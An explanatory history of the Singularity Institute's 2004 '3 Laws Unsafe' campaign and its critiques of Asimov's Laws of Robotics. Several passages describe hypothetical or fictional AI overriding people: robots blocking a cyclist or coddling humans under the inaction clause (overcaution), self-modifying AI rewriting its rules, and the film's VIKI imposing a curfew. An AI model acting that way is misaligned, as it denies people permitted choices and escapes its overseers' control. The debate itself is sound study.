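# The Singularity Institute's 2004 "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

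## The Three Laws, the Singularity Institute and the launch of the campaign

"3 Laws Unsafe" was a public campaign about the ethics of artificial intelligence. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Atlanta, launched it as a website, asimovlaws.com, in July 2004, the week 20th Century Fox released the film *I, Robot*. The film took its title from a book by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey three built-in rules, the Three Laws of Robotics. The institute believed that many people saw these rules as a workable plan for real machines, and it considered that plan dangerous. The essays on the site questioned whether Asimov's Laws, or any short list of fixed rules, could make an advanced AI safe. A fixed rule here means an instruction, written in advance, that an AI must follow regardless of its other goals or what it learns.

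The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. Most of what survives about the campaign's planning and aims comes from the institute's own announcements, found in mailing-list archives and in the posts of a blogger who copied them.

### Asimov's rules and how they fail

Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940, bored with a stock plot in which the robot destroys its maker. He wanted robots that engineers had designed, with safeguards, as engineers design other machines. The information-technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, dates the Laws to that year and credits them to Asimov together with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. They run as follows:

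- First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it "through inaction" let one come to harm.
- Second Law: a robot must do what human beings tell it to do, unless the First Law forbids it.
- Third Law: a robot must "protect its own existence", so far as the first two Laws allow.

As written, the Three Laws have a strict order of priority, so a lower law applies only when the higher laws leave the choice open. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone, but it must walk into a furnace if a human tells it to and no human would be hurt as a result. The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, also requires a robot to step in to prevent harm to humans.

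Asimov's stories depended on the Laws going wrong. He wrote that they held "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with conflicts, and that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people whatever they hope to hear. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief, fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain some robots without the inaction clause. This creates a worse problem, because such a robot could release a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then let it fall.

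"Runaround", which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in March 1942, was the first story to state all three Laws. Two men, Powell and Donovan, have come to Mercury to restart an abandoned mining station, but their life support will soon fail for lack of selenium. Donovan gives a robot, Speedy, a casually worded order to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy does not come back, and the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

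Under the Laws as written, Speedy should go into the pool and get the selenium despite some danger to itself, because the Second Law outranks the Third. In Asimov's fictional "positronic" brain, however, the Laws act as pressures of different strengths, and the ranking holds only because the higher Law normally pushes harder. Here it does not, because Speedy's makers strengthened the Third Law to protect an expensive robot, and Donovan's offhand order put little force behind the Second.

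Asimov describes the conflict only in words, but it can be written in simple notation. Let *P* be the pull of the order, which is the same wherever Speedy stands, and let *D(r)* be the push of self-preservation, which grows as the distance *r* to the danger shrinks. Far from the pool, *P* is greater than *D(r)* and the robot advances, while close to it *D(r)* is greater and the robot backs away. At the distance where *P = D(r)*, it can do neither, and since every point at that distance is equally good, it circles the pool. Clarke compares the deadlock to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that cannot choose between two equally attractive piles of hay.

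Powell orders Speedy back, but the robot's brain is jammed and it can't follow new orders. The men then put oxalic acid, which could destroy the robot, in its path. That raises *D*, and Speedy changes its route until the two pressures balance again. Finally, Powell walks out into the heat and risks his life. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy comes to save him.

The deadlock in the story results from the weights given to the laws, not from a misread word or an exploited loophole. Strict priority among the laws would have prevented it, but would also have sent an expensive robot into danger because of a careless remark, and a robot destroyed at the pool would not bring back any selenium either.

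In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots deduce the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". The law permits a robot to hurt a person for the good of humanity, so the robot must judge what that good is. In a later novel, the robot Daneel, who has tried to live by the law, admits that he could never decide this in practice.

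Still, Asimov regarded the Laws as more than a plot device. When people asked him whether real robots would one day run on them, he would say yes, and that the Laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots, "or with anything else".

### Two earlier critics

Engineers and writers had doubted this well before 2004. In a two-part article in *IEEE Computer*, published in December 1993 and January 1994, Clarke treats the stories as a long thought experiment in design. In the first part, he sorts the failures by type. Some arise from definitions, since a robot needs a definition of "human" and whoever supplies it can narrow it. Others arise from judgement, since nearly any action carries some risk to somebody, and the Laws don't specify how to weigh a likely small injury to one person against an unlikely grave one to another. A single robot's knowledge is also limited. Clarke recalls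 a story in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it, and the drinker dies although neither robot has knowingly harmed anyone. Somebody would also have to check that every robot really carried the Laws and that nobody had tampered with them.

In the second part, Clarke tried to write down the rules that the stories need but never state. A robot must not act at all unless the Laws govern its actions. It must not help to build a robot that lacks them. It must do the job for which its makers programmed it, and where robots supervise other robots, there must be rules about who obeys and protects whom. Each added rule can conflict with the others. Clarke expected that any serious attempt to draft such a code would end in "fuzzy generalities" that a programmer could not use as a specification. He concluded that Asimov's stories refute their own premise by showing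 that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from fiction. Asimov had a professional incentive to look for cases where the Laws fail, and a story can show that a rule fails in some case without showing how often a real machine would meet that case. The drafting exercise is better evidence, since anyone can repeat it and watch the list grow. It counts against rules as a complete and reliable control, which is what Clarke set out to test. It does not make rules useless, and Clarke himself suggested that the content of the Laws could guide the people who design, test and maintain such systems.

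The novelist Robert Sawyer (1991) approached the Laws from a financial angle in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a short essay also dated 1994. Readers kept asking him whether the Laws guided real AI research, and he told them that no existing computer or robot had "even the rudiments" of them. Asimov had imagined intelligent machines arriving all at once, so that their makers could impose constraints on all of them, whereas real AI was arriving gradually. Sawyer's example was Eliza, an early program that played a psychotherapist and had no safeguard against reopening a user's old wounds. If Eliza was too primitive to need one, someone has to decide which later program does, and Sawyer could not see who that would be.

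He also did not expect anyone to adopt such safeguards voluntarily. He wrote that businesses resist them, citing the tobacco, car and nuclear industries, and that the armed forces, which funded much of the research, wanted machines that could harm enemies. Read strictly, the First Law would even forbid a robot to take someone's job.

Sawyer's objection concerns who would install the Laws, and a government could in principle answer it by making them compulsory. Clarke's objection would still apply. The Singularity Institute added a third objection, that such rules are the wrong goal even if they can be made to work.

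### The institute in spring 2004

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then aged twenty, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki. The founders intended to write the software themselves, starting from a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on a mailing list for Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Most of the donors were futurists and transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, according to a Wikipedia entry preserved in a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005).

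Yudkowsky had rejected Asimov's approach before the institute existed. In July 1999 a member of a mailing list complained of a flatmate who thought the Three Laws were the last word on the subject. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: benevolent or disinterested AIs*, replied that the Laws were "a really, really bad idea" and referred him to a long document on AI design for the reasons. Finlayson (1999), in *Re: Asimov Laws*, quotes a summary of those reasons that another list member, Dan Fabulich, wrote in November of that year. Fabulich explained that writing an absolute law into an intelligent program takes more than one line of code, because the programmer must also write code to stop the AI from changing that line, then more code to protect that code, and so on.

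Yudkowsky (2001) presented the full case in June of that year in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work of nearly book length. He defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond that level. Two design constraints follow. A solution may not depend on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since such a solution will eventually fail, and a careful designer should assume that nobody can hold such an AI back by force.

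The Three Laws conflict with both. In his glossary, Yudkowsky dismisses them as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more". He adds that even if someone could implement them, they would be adversarial, because they presuppose a machine that wants to do harm and then restrain it. If the designers impose one rule that conflicts with everything else the AI believes and wants, they need inhibitions to protect the rule, and further inhibitions to protect those. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the regress stops there, since the second layer can protect itself. He worries more about the designers, who come to see every gain in the AI's understanding as another possible way around the rule, and so begin to prefer a stupid machine to a capable one. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

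He proposed instead to work on the goal system, the part of an AI's design that determines what it tries to bring about. His answer to the question of how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goals was "You don't!" In his example, Gandhi could have become evil but did not, because he cared about people and could see that they would suffer if he did. An AI that truly wanted to be Friendly would refuse to make itself unfriendly for the same reason.

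The argument is coherent, but it shifts the difficulty to giving the AI the right goals from the start. The book discusses this at great length, though nobody in 2001 could test it because no self-improving AI existed. Much of the case against rules would not apply to a weaker machine that could not rewrite itself.

In the spring of 2004 the institute was still very small. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, sent out on May 18, Emerson (2004) lists $8,600 in single gifts for March and April, $7,000 of it from one donor, and five monthly contributions totaling $280. Emerson also asks major donors for $10,000 in matching funds, so that Yudkowsky could draw "a subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. One supporter had pledged the first $2,000. The development team for what was to be the world's first artificial general intelligence had two confirmed members, including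 Yudkowsky, and volunteers met in an online chat room on Sunday evenings. The institute's policy was not to start such a project until it had proved that the net result would be good for humanity, which it had not yet done.

The institute had recently appointed two people whose jobs included outreach. On March 4 it announced Tyler Emerson as executive director, responsible for management, marketing and fundraising. The 2005 Wikipedia entry counts him as its second full-time employee. On April 7 it named Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered there for two years, as part-time advocacy director. Anissimov's website, Accelerating Future, already had a glossary entry criticizing Asimov's Laws. *Asimov Laws* (2004) expresses amazement that "there are still people who take these laws seriously". It also argues, as Yudkowsky's glossary does not, that the Laws look simple because words like "harm"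 feel simple to a human reader, which hides the enormous amount of detail a programmer would have to supply.

### From the May call to the July release

The institute had posted its first notice of the campaign on its website by May 10, 2004, when a blogger copied it. *3 Laws Unsafe* (Singularity Institute, 2004) presents the project as a continuation of Asimov's own work, since he had often explored the failures of the Laws himself. The institute wanted to encourage "critical, technical thinking" about whether the Laws were real solutions, and it invited volunteers to join a mailing list and an internal wiki.

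On the same day, subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list, extropy-chat, were already arguing about the idea. Mike Lorrey suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide it was no longer a robot, so the Laws no longer applied to it. Tymes (2004) agreed with Lorrey overall, but replied in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute* that a programmer could close that loophole by starting the rule with "This unit" instead of "A robot".

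The May 18 bulletin listed the campaign first and called it urgent. Emerson asked for designers to build the site as a blog, writers to supply content, and promoters to get the site "a high search engine ranking" for combinations of words related to the film. The plan relied largely on search traffic. The institute had no money for advertising, but the studio was spending over $100 million on a film that would prompt people to search for Asimov's Laws.

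The plot also suited the campaign's purpose. In *I, Robot*, a central computer named VIKI concludes that humans will cause their own extinction if left to themselves. It reinterprets the Three Laws, using the same reasoning as the Zeroth Law, and sends robots into the streets to enforce a curfew.

The press release went out on Thursday, July 15, although the 2005 Wikipedia entry says the site opened a day earlier. Emerson posted the release to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, as *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004), and sent the same text to extropy-chat. The release announced articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog with news and commentary on the film and the Laws, a free newsletter, and a reading list on topics ranging from the future of AI to cognitive science and nanotechnology.

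Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" in thinking about powerful AI, and described the constraints it portrayed as "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking". Anissimov justified the campaign more cautiously. He granted that AI had "a dubious history of false starts", but expected growing computing power and knowledge of the brain to produce it eventually, and wanted "more considerate thinkers" to join the discussion before then.

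Emerson also presented the institute's own work as the alternative, a "detailed approach" that used advanced technical research to create a humane mind. This description was generous, since he had told readers of the May bulletin that "a great deal of work remains to be done" on the theory of Friendliness. In July the institute could offer the public a criticism of the Laws and a research programme, but no working substitute. The film opened across the United States the next day, July 16, and took $52.2 million in its first weekend.

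## What the essays argued

The launch announcement promised "articles by several authors" but named none of them. A Finnish blogger later named three, Anders Sandberg, Michael Anissimov and the science fiction novelist Greg Bear, and quoted a few lines from each. The post, *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (2004), roughly "Windmills to Splinters", was published on July 16, the day the film opened. The blogger put the Finnish abbreviation for "among others" before the names, so the site had further authors, including Michael Roy Ames, who wrote an essay titled "One Law To Rule Them All".

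Most of these writers had ties to the institute. Anissimov was its advocacy director, and Emerson thanked Ames in the May bulletin as one of nine volunteers. Sandberg, the science director of a Swedish think tank called Eudoxa, had written an endorsement that the same bulletin reprinted. He praised the institute as one of the few organisations that studied "general motivational systems" and how to design them to produce the desired behaviour. Bear's connection was to Asimov. He, Gregory Benford and David Brin had written a trilogy of novels set in Asimov's Foundation universe.

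Yudkowsky may also have contributed. By May the institute's own website had a page called "Why We Need Friendly AI", which the bulletin advertised as explaining why Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, is "no friend to Friendly AI research". It is unclear whether the page also appeared on the campaign site.

Bear's full essay is still on his website. The other essays are known mainly through short quotations, which tend to give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

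### Ames on the inaction clause

Ames objected to the First Law's inaction clause. A phrase attributed to his essay gives the result he feared, that people would become "coddled infants". Whatever steps Ames himself took, the wording of the Laws supplies a short route to that conclusion:

1. A robot must prevent any harm to a human that it is able to prevent.
2. Almost everything people do carries some risk of harm.
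3. The First Law outranks the Second, so nobody can order a robot to stop protecting them.

Robots would therefore take one decision after another out of people's hands, and people could not call them off.

Other readers of Asimov had the same worry. *Three laws for the robot-kings*, a blog post from December 2003, before the campaign, describes robots that would have to police what people eat and stop their cars. Another post, *Asimov's First Law*, appeared when the film came out and does not mention the campaign. It points out that people are constantly being harmed all over the world, even if only physical harm counts. A robot with the First Law would therefore set off on "a frenzied quest" to stop all of it, even though the author only wanted something to vacuum the floors. The post blames the literal-mindedness of machines, which "don't know the meaning of 'within reason.'"

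This second version of the worry does not quite fit with Ames's. The clause covers every human being, so a single robot would have little time to coddle its owner, because it would go wherever it could prevent the most harm. People would become coddled infants only once there were enough robots to deal with the small dangers as well as the worst ones.

An invented example, which does not come from the campaign, shows how small those dangers can be. A person orders a robot to let them cycle to work. The ride carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury, and staying at home, let us suppose, carries none. Let *h* be the probability that a human comes to harm under each option:

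- *h*(ride) = 0.000001
- *h*(home) = 0

Under strict priority, the robot compares the two risks before it considers anything else. Staying home carries the lower risk, so the robot blocks the door. The order to let the person go comes under the Second Law, which matters only when the two risks are exactly equal. The robot would still block the door if the risk of the ride were cut to one in a billion or the order were given more firmly. Two real activities almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the Second Law would rarely affect what the robot does.

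A defender of the Laws could reasonably reply that locking someone in the house is itself a harm, which fits Asimov's "Liar!", where hurt feelings count as harm. The robot would then have to compare a certain, mild harm with a very unlikely injury, and the First Law contains no rule for comparing them. Clarke had noticed the same gap in 1993.

Another possible repair is to let the robot ignore small risks, such as those below one in 100,000, so that the cyclist can ride to work. However, someone who rides to work 250 days a year for 40 years makes 10,000 trips, with a combined risk of about one in a hundred. A robot that judges each trip separately will allow them all, but one that judges the habit as a whole will forbid it. Even two working weeks of rides, taken together, reach the limit. The designer therefore has to choose both a threshold and the stretch of behaviour to which it applies,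 and the Laws specify neither. The robot in "Runaround" weighs its Laws instead of ranking them, which would also let the cyclist ride, but somebody must then choose the weights.

The objection is therefore sound against the First Law as written, when the Law has strict priority and "harm" means any risk of injury. It is weaker against Asimov's fictional robots, because most of them let people take ordinary risks, though the text of the Laws does not explain why.

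### Sandberg on simplicity

The Finnish post quotes one sentence by Sandberg. He considers the website necessary as a reminder that simplicity "isn't to be trusted unconditionally", and he values it for showing the "fascinating array of possibilities" in AI ethics. The sentence begins with "This is where", so it concludes an argument that the blogger left out, and any account of the premises would be a guess.

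The Three Laws are appealing partly because anyone can memorise them, and Sandberg warns against treating this as a sign that they would work. The word "unconditionally" makes the conclusion mild, since a reader could agree with it and still believe that some simple rules are good. A longer list would not necessarily be safer either, as Clarke's drafting exercise had shown.

Sandberg's tone is also milder than Emerson's in the press release, and he seems to have wanted readers to find the subject interesting as well as alarming.

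### Anissimov on rules and goals

The fullest account of Anissimov's case against rules is by the science journalist Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*. Brown quotes a 2004 essay in which Anissimov warned that turning a list of statements into a mind that believes or obeys them is "not so straightforward". Brown does not name the essay or the campaign, so the essay may not be the one on the site. He paraphrases the rest of the argument. Any set of rules will have conflicts and grey areas. A robot might misapply a law in a complicated situation, especially if it did not understand why the law existed, and a robot that reprogrammed itself to cope with new circumstances might alter its rules in unexpected ways. Anissimov's remedy was a "friendly AI" that loves humanity.

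The point about understanding is the most useful of these, and Asimov had already illustrated it. In "Little Lost Robot", robots that drag workers away from harmless doses of radiation are following the First Law exactly. They do not understand what the law is for, so they cannot tell when following it no longer serves that purpose. The point about reprogramming depends on a machine that could rewrite its own instructions and had reason to do so, and no such machine existed in 2004.

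In the lines that appear in the Finnish post, Anissimov made a different point. He wrote that present-day human goals are "derivatives of our original evolutionary goals". He argued that people may be less barbaric and narrow-minded than their ancestors, but evolution still shaped what they want. Even if they decided to throw out their original goals altogether, they would have to base that choice on something they already cared about, so it "would still somehow derive from the root goals".

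Anissimov argued that nobody fully escapes their starting point, because evolution supplied the goals people start with and people can judge a change of goals only by the goals they have. The copied lines concern only human beings and do not include what Anissimov went on to say about AI, but they resemble Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi. If the same holds for machines, the goals an AI starts with will influence every later revision, and a designer should worry more about those goals than about any rule added afterwards.

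But by Anissimov's own account, people have moved a long way from their ancestors even though their goals kept deriving from the same root. Evolution favoured those who left descendants, yet many people now choose to have no children. A goal can therefore derive from another and end up opposed to it. Good starting goals might be necessary for a good AI, but the word "somehow" leaves open how much of them would survive.

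### The "Asimov Laws" entry

The glossary entry on Anissimov's website, *Asimov Laws*, attacks the Laws more systematically. It was circulating by May 10, two months before the launch, so it is background to the campaign and not one of its essays. It makes four charges: the Laws are too simplistic, open to varying interpretations, "anthropocentrically biased" (too centred on human ways of thinking) and adversarial. It then lists three assumptions on which the Laws supposedly rest, all of which it calls false:

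- AIs cannot become independent moral agents, and certainly cannot have a morality kinder than that of humans.
- AIs will always be mechanical, both in how they look and in how they think.
- Making an AI friendly to humans is much like coercing a human into being friendly.

The first two assumptions are hard to find in Asimov's stories. His robot Daneel passes for a human, and he and another robot work out the Zeroth Law and agonise over what it demands, which looks much like moral agency. The entry may more fairly describe people who quote the Laws without having read the stories. The assumption about coercion matters most to the institute, because it restates Yudkowsky's charge that rules presuppose a machine that wants to do harm.

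The entry's best argument is that the Laws look simple only to humans, for whom words like "harm" are "semantic primitives", ideas so basic that they need no further explanation. The Laws' 61 words mostly name what a specification would have to define, without defining it.

This argument applies to any rule written in ordinary words, however carefully drafted, including alternatives such as "love humanity" and "be friendly". These are no more basic than "do not harm", and a machine needs the same background to follow them as it does to follow the First Law. The entry fairly describes the study of AI friendliness as only "an attempt to go beyond" Asimov's Laws.

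### Bear's admiration for the Laws

Greg Bear's contribution, *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, calls the Three Laws "almost self-evident as guidelines for any variety of artificial servant", or at least for one that can take significant action, and does not condemn Asimov. The essay on Bear's website is undated and does not mention the campaign, but it ends with the line that the Finnish blogger quoted from him: "Are the Ten Commandments nothing more than a wordy expansion of the Three Laws?" Bear explains that a thermostat has no use for the Laws but a spaceship's computer might. He adds that both science fiction writers and robot designers take the Laws for granted. He names no such designer, and Sawyer had told his own readers that no existing robot had even the rudiments of them.

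Much of the essay is literary history. Bear moves from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave robots their name, to the Golem of Prague, a clay protector that grows too powerful and gets out of control. He treats Frankenstein's monster as the result of "another kind of programming error", because its maker gave it life and then neglected its moral education. Asimov's robots are innocent by comparison. Bear writes that when they fail, the cause is usually a contradiction within the Laws or some unexpected mutation, such as telepathy.

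Bear knew that the Laws break down. He was most interested in what happens to Daneel under the Zeroth Law. Daneel becomes a secret manipulator of history, "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", and in the trilogy by Bear and his colleagues he is a tragic figure worn down by the burden. The essay comes closest to a formal argument when Bear reasons that the Zeroth Law cannot be applied without interpreting the circumstances, and that a robot that interprets circumstances to decide whom it may harm needs "the equivalent of a conscience".

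That conclusion is close to the institute's own. If the highest rule works only in a machine with a conscience, the machine's good behavior depends on its conscience rather than on the rule. Bear does not make this point, though, and never suggests that engineers should give up the Laws. He ends by wondering whether people are any better than the robots. He also imagines a robot with a quantum brain that might be able to act in several branches of reality at once, and asks what it should do if killing a human in one branch would save humanity in all the others. He presents this puzzle as proof that writers can go on playing with the Laws, and does not answer it.

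The essays did not all agree. The site's best-known author considered the Three Laws a sensible starting point and a permanent source of good stories.

### Three separate claims

The campaign's slogan covers at least three claims: that Asimov's Three Laws fail, that any short list of rules would fail, and that constraining a mind with rules is the wrong approach even if the rules work. A reader can accept one without the others, and the surviving texts do not support them equally.

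The case against Asimov's own Laws is strong. Ames's objection follows from their wording, the glossary entry explains why that wording is incomplete, and Bear, who likes the Laws, finds contradictions in them. The question in the press release was only whether the Laws were "truly reasonable" as a guide for future AI, and this evidence is enough to answer no.

The claim about every short list needs an argument that covers lists nobody has written yet. Brown's summary of Anissimov comes closest to giving one, by asserting that rules always conflict. But a single rule has no other rule to conflict with, and strict priority settles the conflicts among Asimov's three. The cyclist is stuck at home because the ranking works as designed. The argument from language is better, since every list uses words, but it shows only that a list is useless to a machine that does not understand it. People live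 by short lists, such as the Ten Commandments, and use judgement to fill in the rest. The surviving quotations give no reason why a machine with comparable judgement could not do the same.

The campaign's texts contain little argument for the claim that rules are the wrong approach altogether. Emerson contrasted the constraints in the film with "creating a mind that is humane in nature", and the glossary entry compared rules to coercion. The full argument was in Yudkowsky's 2001 book. He had given another reason in the May bulletin, when asked whether he wanted an AI with the moral depth of Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He replied that people who are less good than Gandhi can still see that he is better than they are, so they have a direction in which to improve. A Friendly AI, he said, should be able to move in that direction too, possibly further than any human has. Three permanent laws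 would presumably limit it to what its makers understood when they wrote them. This argument is attractive, but it relies on people being able to tell a machine that has improved morally from one that has merely changed.

The comparison with coercion also fits Asimov's robots badly. In a 1980 essay that Brown quotes, Asimov explained that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it". They have no suppressed wish to hurt anyone. Their Laws are close to what the institute called a goal system, which leaves little difference between a rule and a goal. An AI that sincerely wanted, above all else, to keep humans from harm would keep the cyclist at home just as firmly as one that was forced to. Ames's "coddled infants" are therefore at least as much a warning about which goals to give an AI as a reason not to constrain one, and anyone trying to build machines that love humanity has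 to address that warning too.

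## How readers responded in 2004

Two widely read websites carried news of the campaign on July 16, the day the film opened, and Emerson wrote the notice on both. Boing Boing, a group blog, printed his few sentences under his name without comment. Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit stories and argue about them, combined his notice with a film review by a reader named Rob Carr. The story, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, drew 639 comments.

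That was a large audience for a charity that had been seeking $10,000 in matching funds two months earlier. But only about four of the comments on display clearly discuss the site. Most are about the film, including Will Smith's acting, the soundtrack, and how the studio got away with using the name US Robotics.

Elsewhere, mainly sympathisers spread the news. On July 17 a Physics Forums member called Ontoplankton, who already admired the institute's work on Friendly AI, started a thread about the campaign, *Are Asimov's three laws of robotics safe?* (2004), which had 15 posts by August 9. The blogger who had copied the May notice also reprinted the press release, again under the title *3 Laws Unsafe*. Neither that post nor the Finnish post *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* received any comments.

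No visitor figures for the site seem to survive, and no newspaper or magazine reports on the campaign have been found. Journalists were interested in the subject, however. On July 23, 2004, WBUR's *Roboticists on Isaac Asimov and the Human-Robot Relationship* featured Helen Greiner of iRobot, Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab and Dan Koditschek of the University of Michigan, but nobody from the institute.

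The film also prompted arguments about the Laws independently of the institute. A thread on the community site MetaFilter, *Et tu, C3PO?* (2004), and the blog posts *Danger, Will Robinson!* (2004) and *On I, Robot and Machine Intelligence* (2004) raise many of the same problems as the campaign without mentioning it. Similar arguments from that summer are therefore poor evidence of the campaign's influence.

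### Reactions to the site

A Slashdot reader called GPLDAN complained that the story sent people to "a poorly organized website" when it could have just printed the Laws. He still thought the site dealt with real gaps in the Laws, and he added some examples. In one, two children amuse themselves for hours by telling a robot to pick up a broom and then not to pick it up. Ranking the Laws doesn't resolve this because both orders fall under the Second Law, which conflicts with itself when people give contradictory orders.

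Another reader, prgrmr, accused the site of avoiding the Zeroth Law and glossing over how Asimov's robots had the Laws wired into their brains. The first complaint was at least partly unfair if the site carried Bear's full essay, which discusses the Zeroth Law at length.

On its site, the institute also asked people seeing the film that weekend to print and hand out a flyer. It predicted that, with "hundreds" of people doing so, awareness of AI ethics "should increase significantly". A reader called potus98 quoted the request and imagined a Slashdot user trying it as a chat-up line, offering coffee, a talk about AI ethics and a ride in his father's car. The number of people who handed out the flyer is unknown.

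### Whether anybody believed in the Laws

The most common objection was that Asimov had already shown the flaws in his Laws, so the site was attacking a view nobody held. One Slashdot reader wrote that the Laws were meant to produce better stories, not better robots, and compared them to the locked room in a murder mystery. A Physics Forums staff member agreed that the Laws were fictional devices, which had to be "immediately plausible, but no more than that".

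Other readers replied that plenty of people did take the Laws literally. A Slashdot user called ooby had met some, and said they tended to admit they had never read the stories. There is some independent evidence that people held this belief. In the 1999 mailing-list exchange that Finlayson preserved, Fabulich was answering someone who called the Laws "well-founded" and saw no reason not to build them into machines. The MetaFilter thread began with a list of deaths in automated factories and the question of whether to make the Laws compulsory. As late as 2021, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck wrote in *The Laws Of Robotics* that when the conversation turns to machine ethics, journalists and policymakers often respond that Asimov has already solved the problem.

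A researcher at the University of Memphis e-mailed a few colleagues in AI and robotics to ask whether anyone could implement the Laws, and published their replies on an undated university page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California replied that every roboticist knew the Laws, but that the field did not take them seriously enough to put them in its textbooks.

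The best answer to the objection came from a supporter of the campaign in the Physics Forums thread, who conceded that few real AI projects proposed to use the Laws but argued that the case against them also applied to any approach based on "a few (or many) unchangeable moral rules". This gives the campaign a target worth criticizing, but the thread contains no separate argument against rules other than Asimov's.

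The objection therefore has some force if the campaign was addressing AI researchers, but much less if it was addressing the public, as a website timed for a summer film plainly was. Slashdot was still asking its readers about the Laws in 2018, in *Could Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics Ensure Safe AI?*, and one highly rated reply said the whole point of the Laws was to illustrate their own holes.

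### Laws written in mathematics

Some of Asimov's readers objected that the site had attacked the wrong text. A Slashdot user called Geckoman pointed out that the real laws in the stories are mathematical structures too complicated to put easily into human language, and that the familiar English sentences are only a summary, like a student's study notes. Another reader recalled that a robot would more or less have to destroy itself to get around the laws. On this view, looking for loopholes in the wording is a mistake.

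This is a fair point about the fiction, but Asimov never wrote the mathematics. Anyone who wants to build a robot that follows the Laws has only the English to work from, and must decide what the equations should be. Even with mathematical Laws, the robot Speedy in "Runaround" got stuck circling the pool because two precise quantities balanced. Wiring a law into the hardware makes it harder to remove, as prgrmr said, but does not improve it.

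Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, argued in his reply to the University of Memphis survey that the behaviour of a robot clever enough to understand "harm" would probably emerge from many simpler systems working together, rather than from a set of tidy rules. He said its makers would not know the internal language in which to write the law. He compared the task to using brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law, and asked how many millions of neurons the surgeon would have to adjust.

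The extropy-chat discussion of May 10 was about the same gap between words and code. Mike Lorrey argued that programming languages and processors change over time, much as legal dictionaries do, so an old rule could acquire a new meaning. He also asked how anyone could be sure that a compiler, the program that turns written code into machine instructions, was translating the code faithfully. Tymes thought these problems were manageable, because basic commands such as "and" keep their meaning and people had checked the common compilers thoroughly, although a tampered compiler could in theory hide its own tampering. Tymes saw English as the bigger problem, because it keeps changing and a programmer can translate only a "snapshot" of it into code.

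Lorrey suggested that an AI might stop counting itself as a robot because it had decided it was a god. Tymes's wording, "This unit", prevents this because it refers to one particular machine, whatever that machine thinks it is. Tymes argued that the rule would even cover robots that the machine built, since any harm they did would be indirect harm by the machine itself.

But the same method does not work for "human being", which Tymes left undefined, along with "harm". A designer cannot point to every person, including those not yet born, so the rule needs a general description of a human. *Danger, Will Robinson!* warns that somebody might persuade a robot to leave a group of people out of that description, and a Slashdot reader made the same point with a reference to Nazi racial ideas. Lorrey's AI has to want a way out of the Laws, but a robot with the wrong definition of "human" could hurt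 people while trying to obey them.

### Freedom as a kind of harm

A user called mark-t gave the most careful defence of the Laws on Slashdot. He was answering the familiar complaint that a robot might not let anyone cross a street, because they might get hurt. He argued that it was a mistake to assume that a simply worded law must contain simply defined words. Stopping people from living their ordinary lives harms them psychologically, he said, so a sensible robot would weigh how bad each harm was, how likely it was and how well the person could recover from it, and choose whatever did the least harm overall. He allowed a little extra weight for the welfare of humanity in general, so that a robot could report a robbery even though the thief would suffer in prison.

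This gives the First Law the rule for comparing harms that it lacked in the cycling example. Suppose that a day of confinement counts as 1 unit of harm, and that the ride has a one-in-a-million chance of an injury that counts as *S* units. The robot should let the person ride when:

*S* × 0.000001 < 1

The robot's decision depends on *S*, the number of units of harm assigned to the injury, and changes at *S* = 1,000,000. If the injury counts as 100,000 units, the expected harm of the ride is 0.1, and the robot steps aside. If it counts as 10 million, the expected harm is 10, and the robot blocks the door.

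The proposal has a real advantage over a rule that simply ignores small risks, because it no longer matters whether the robot judges one trip or a lifetime of them. Over 10,000 rides, the expected harm in the first case rises from 0.1 to about 1,000, but the harm of confinement rises from 1 to 10,000, so the cyclist still gets to ride. (This assumes that each day indoors is as bad as the last.)

It cannot supply the value of *S*. The Laws don't specify how many days of lost freedom equal a broken leg or a death, and the robot's behaviour depends entirely on that number. The problem therefore becomes how to define "harm". Another commenter asked whether a robot should rip the cigarette from a smoker's mouth. Smoking is much more dangerous than one bicycle ride, so a robot whose weights let the cyclist ride might well take the cigarette. Mark-t's appeal to "normal and proper behaviour" might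 let the smoker keep it, but would make the robot's behaviour depend on which risks its society accepts.

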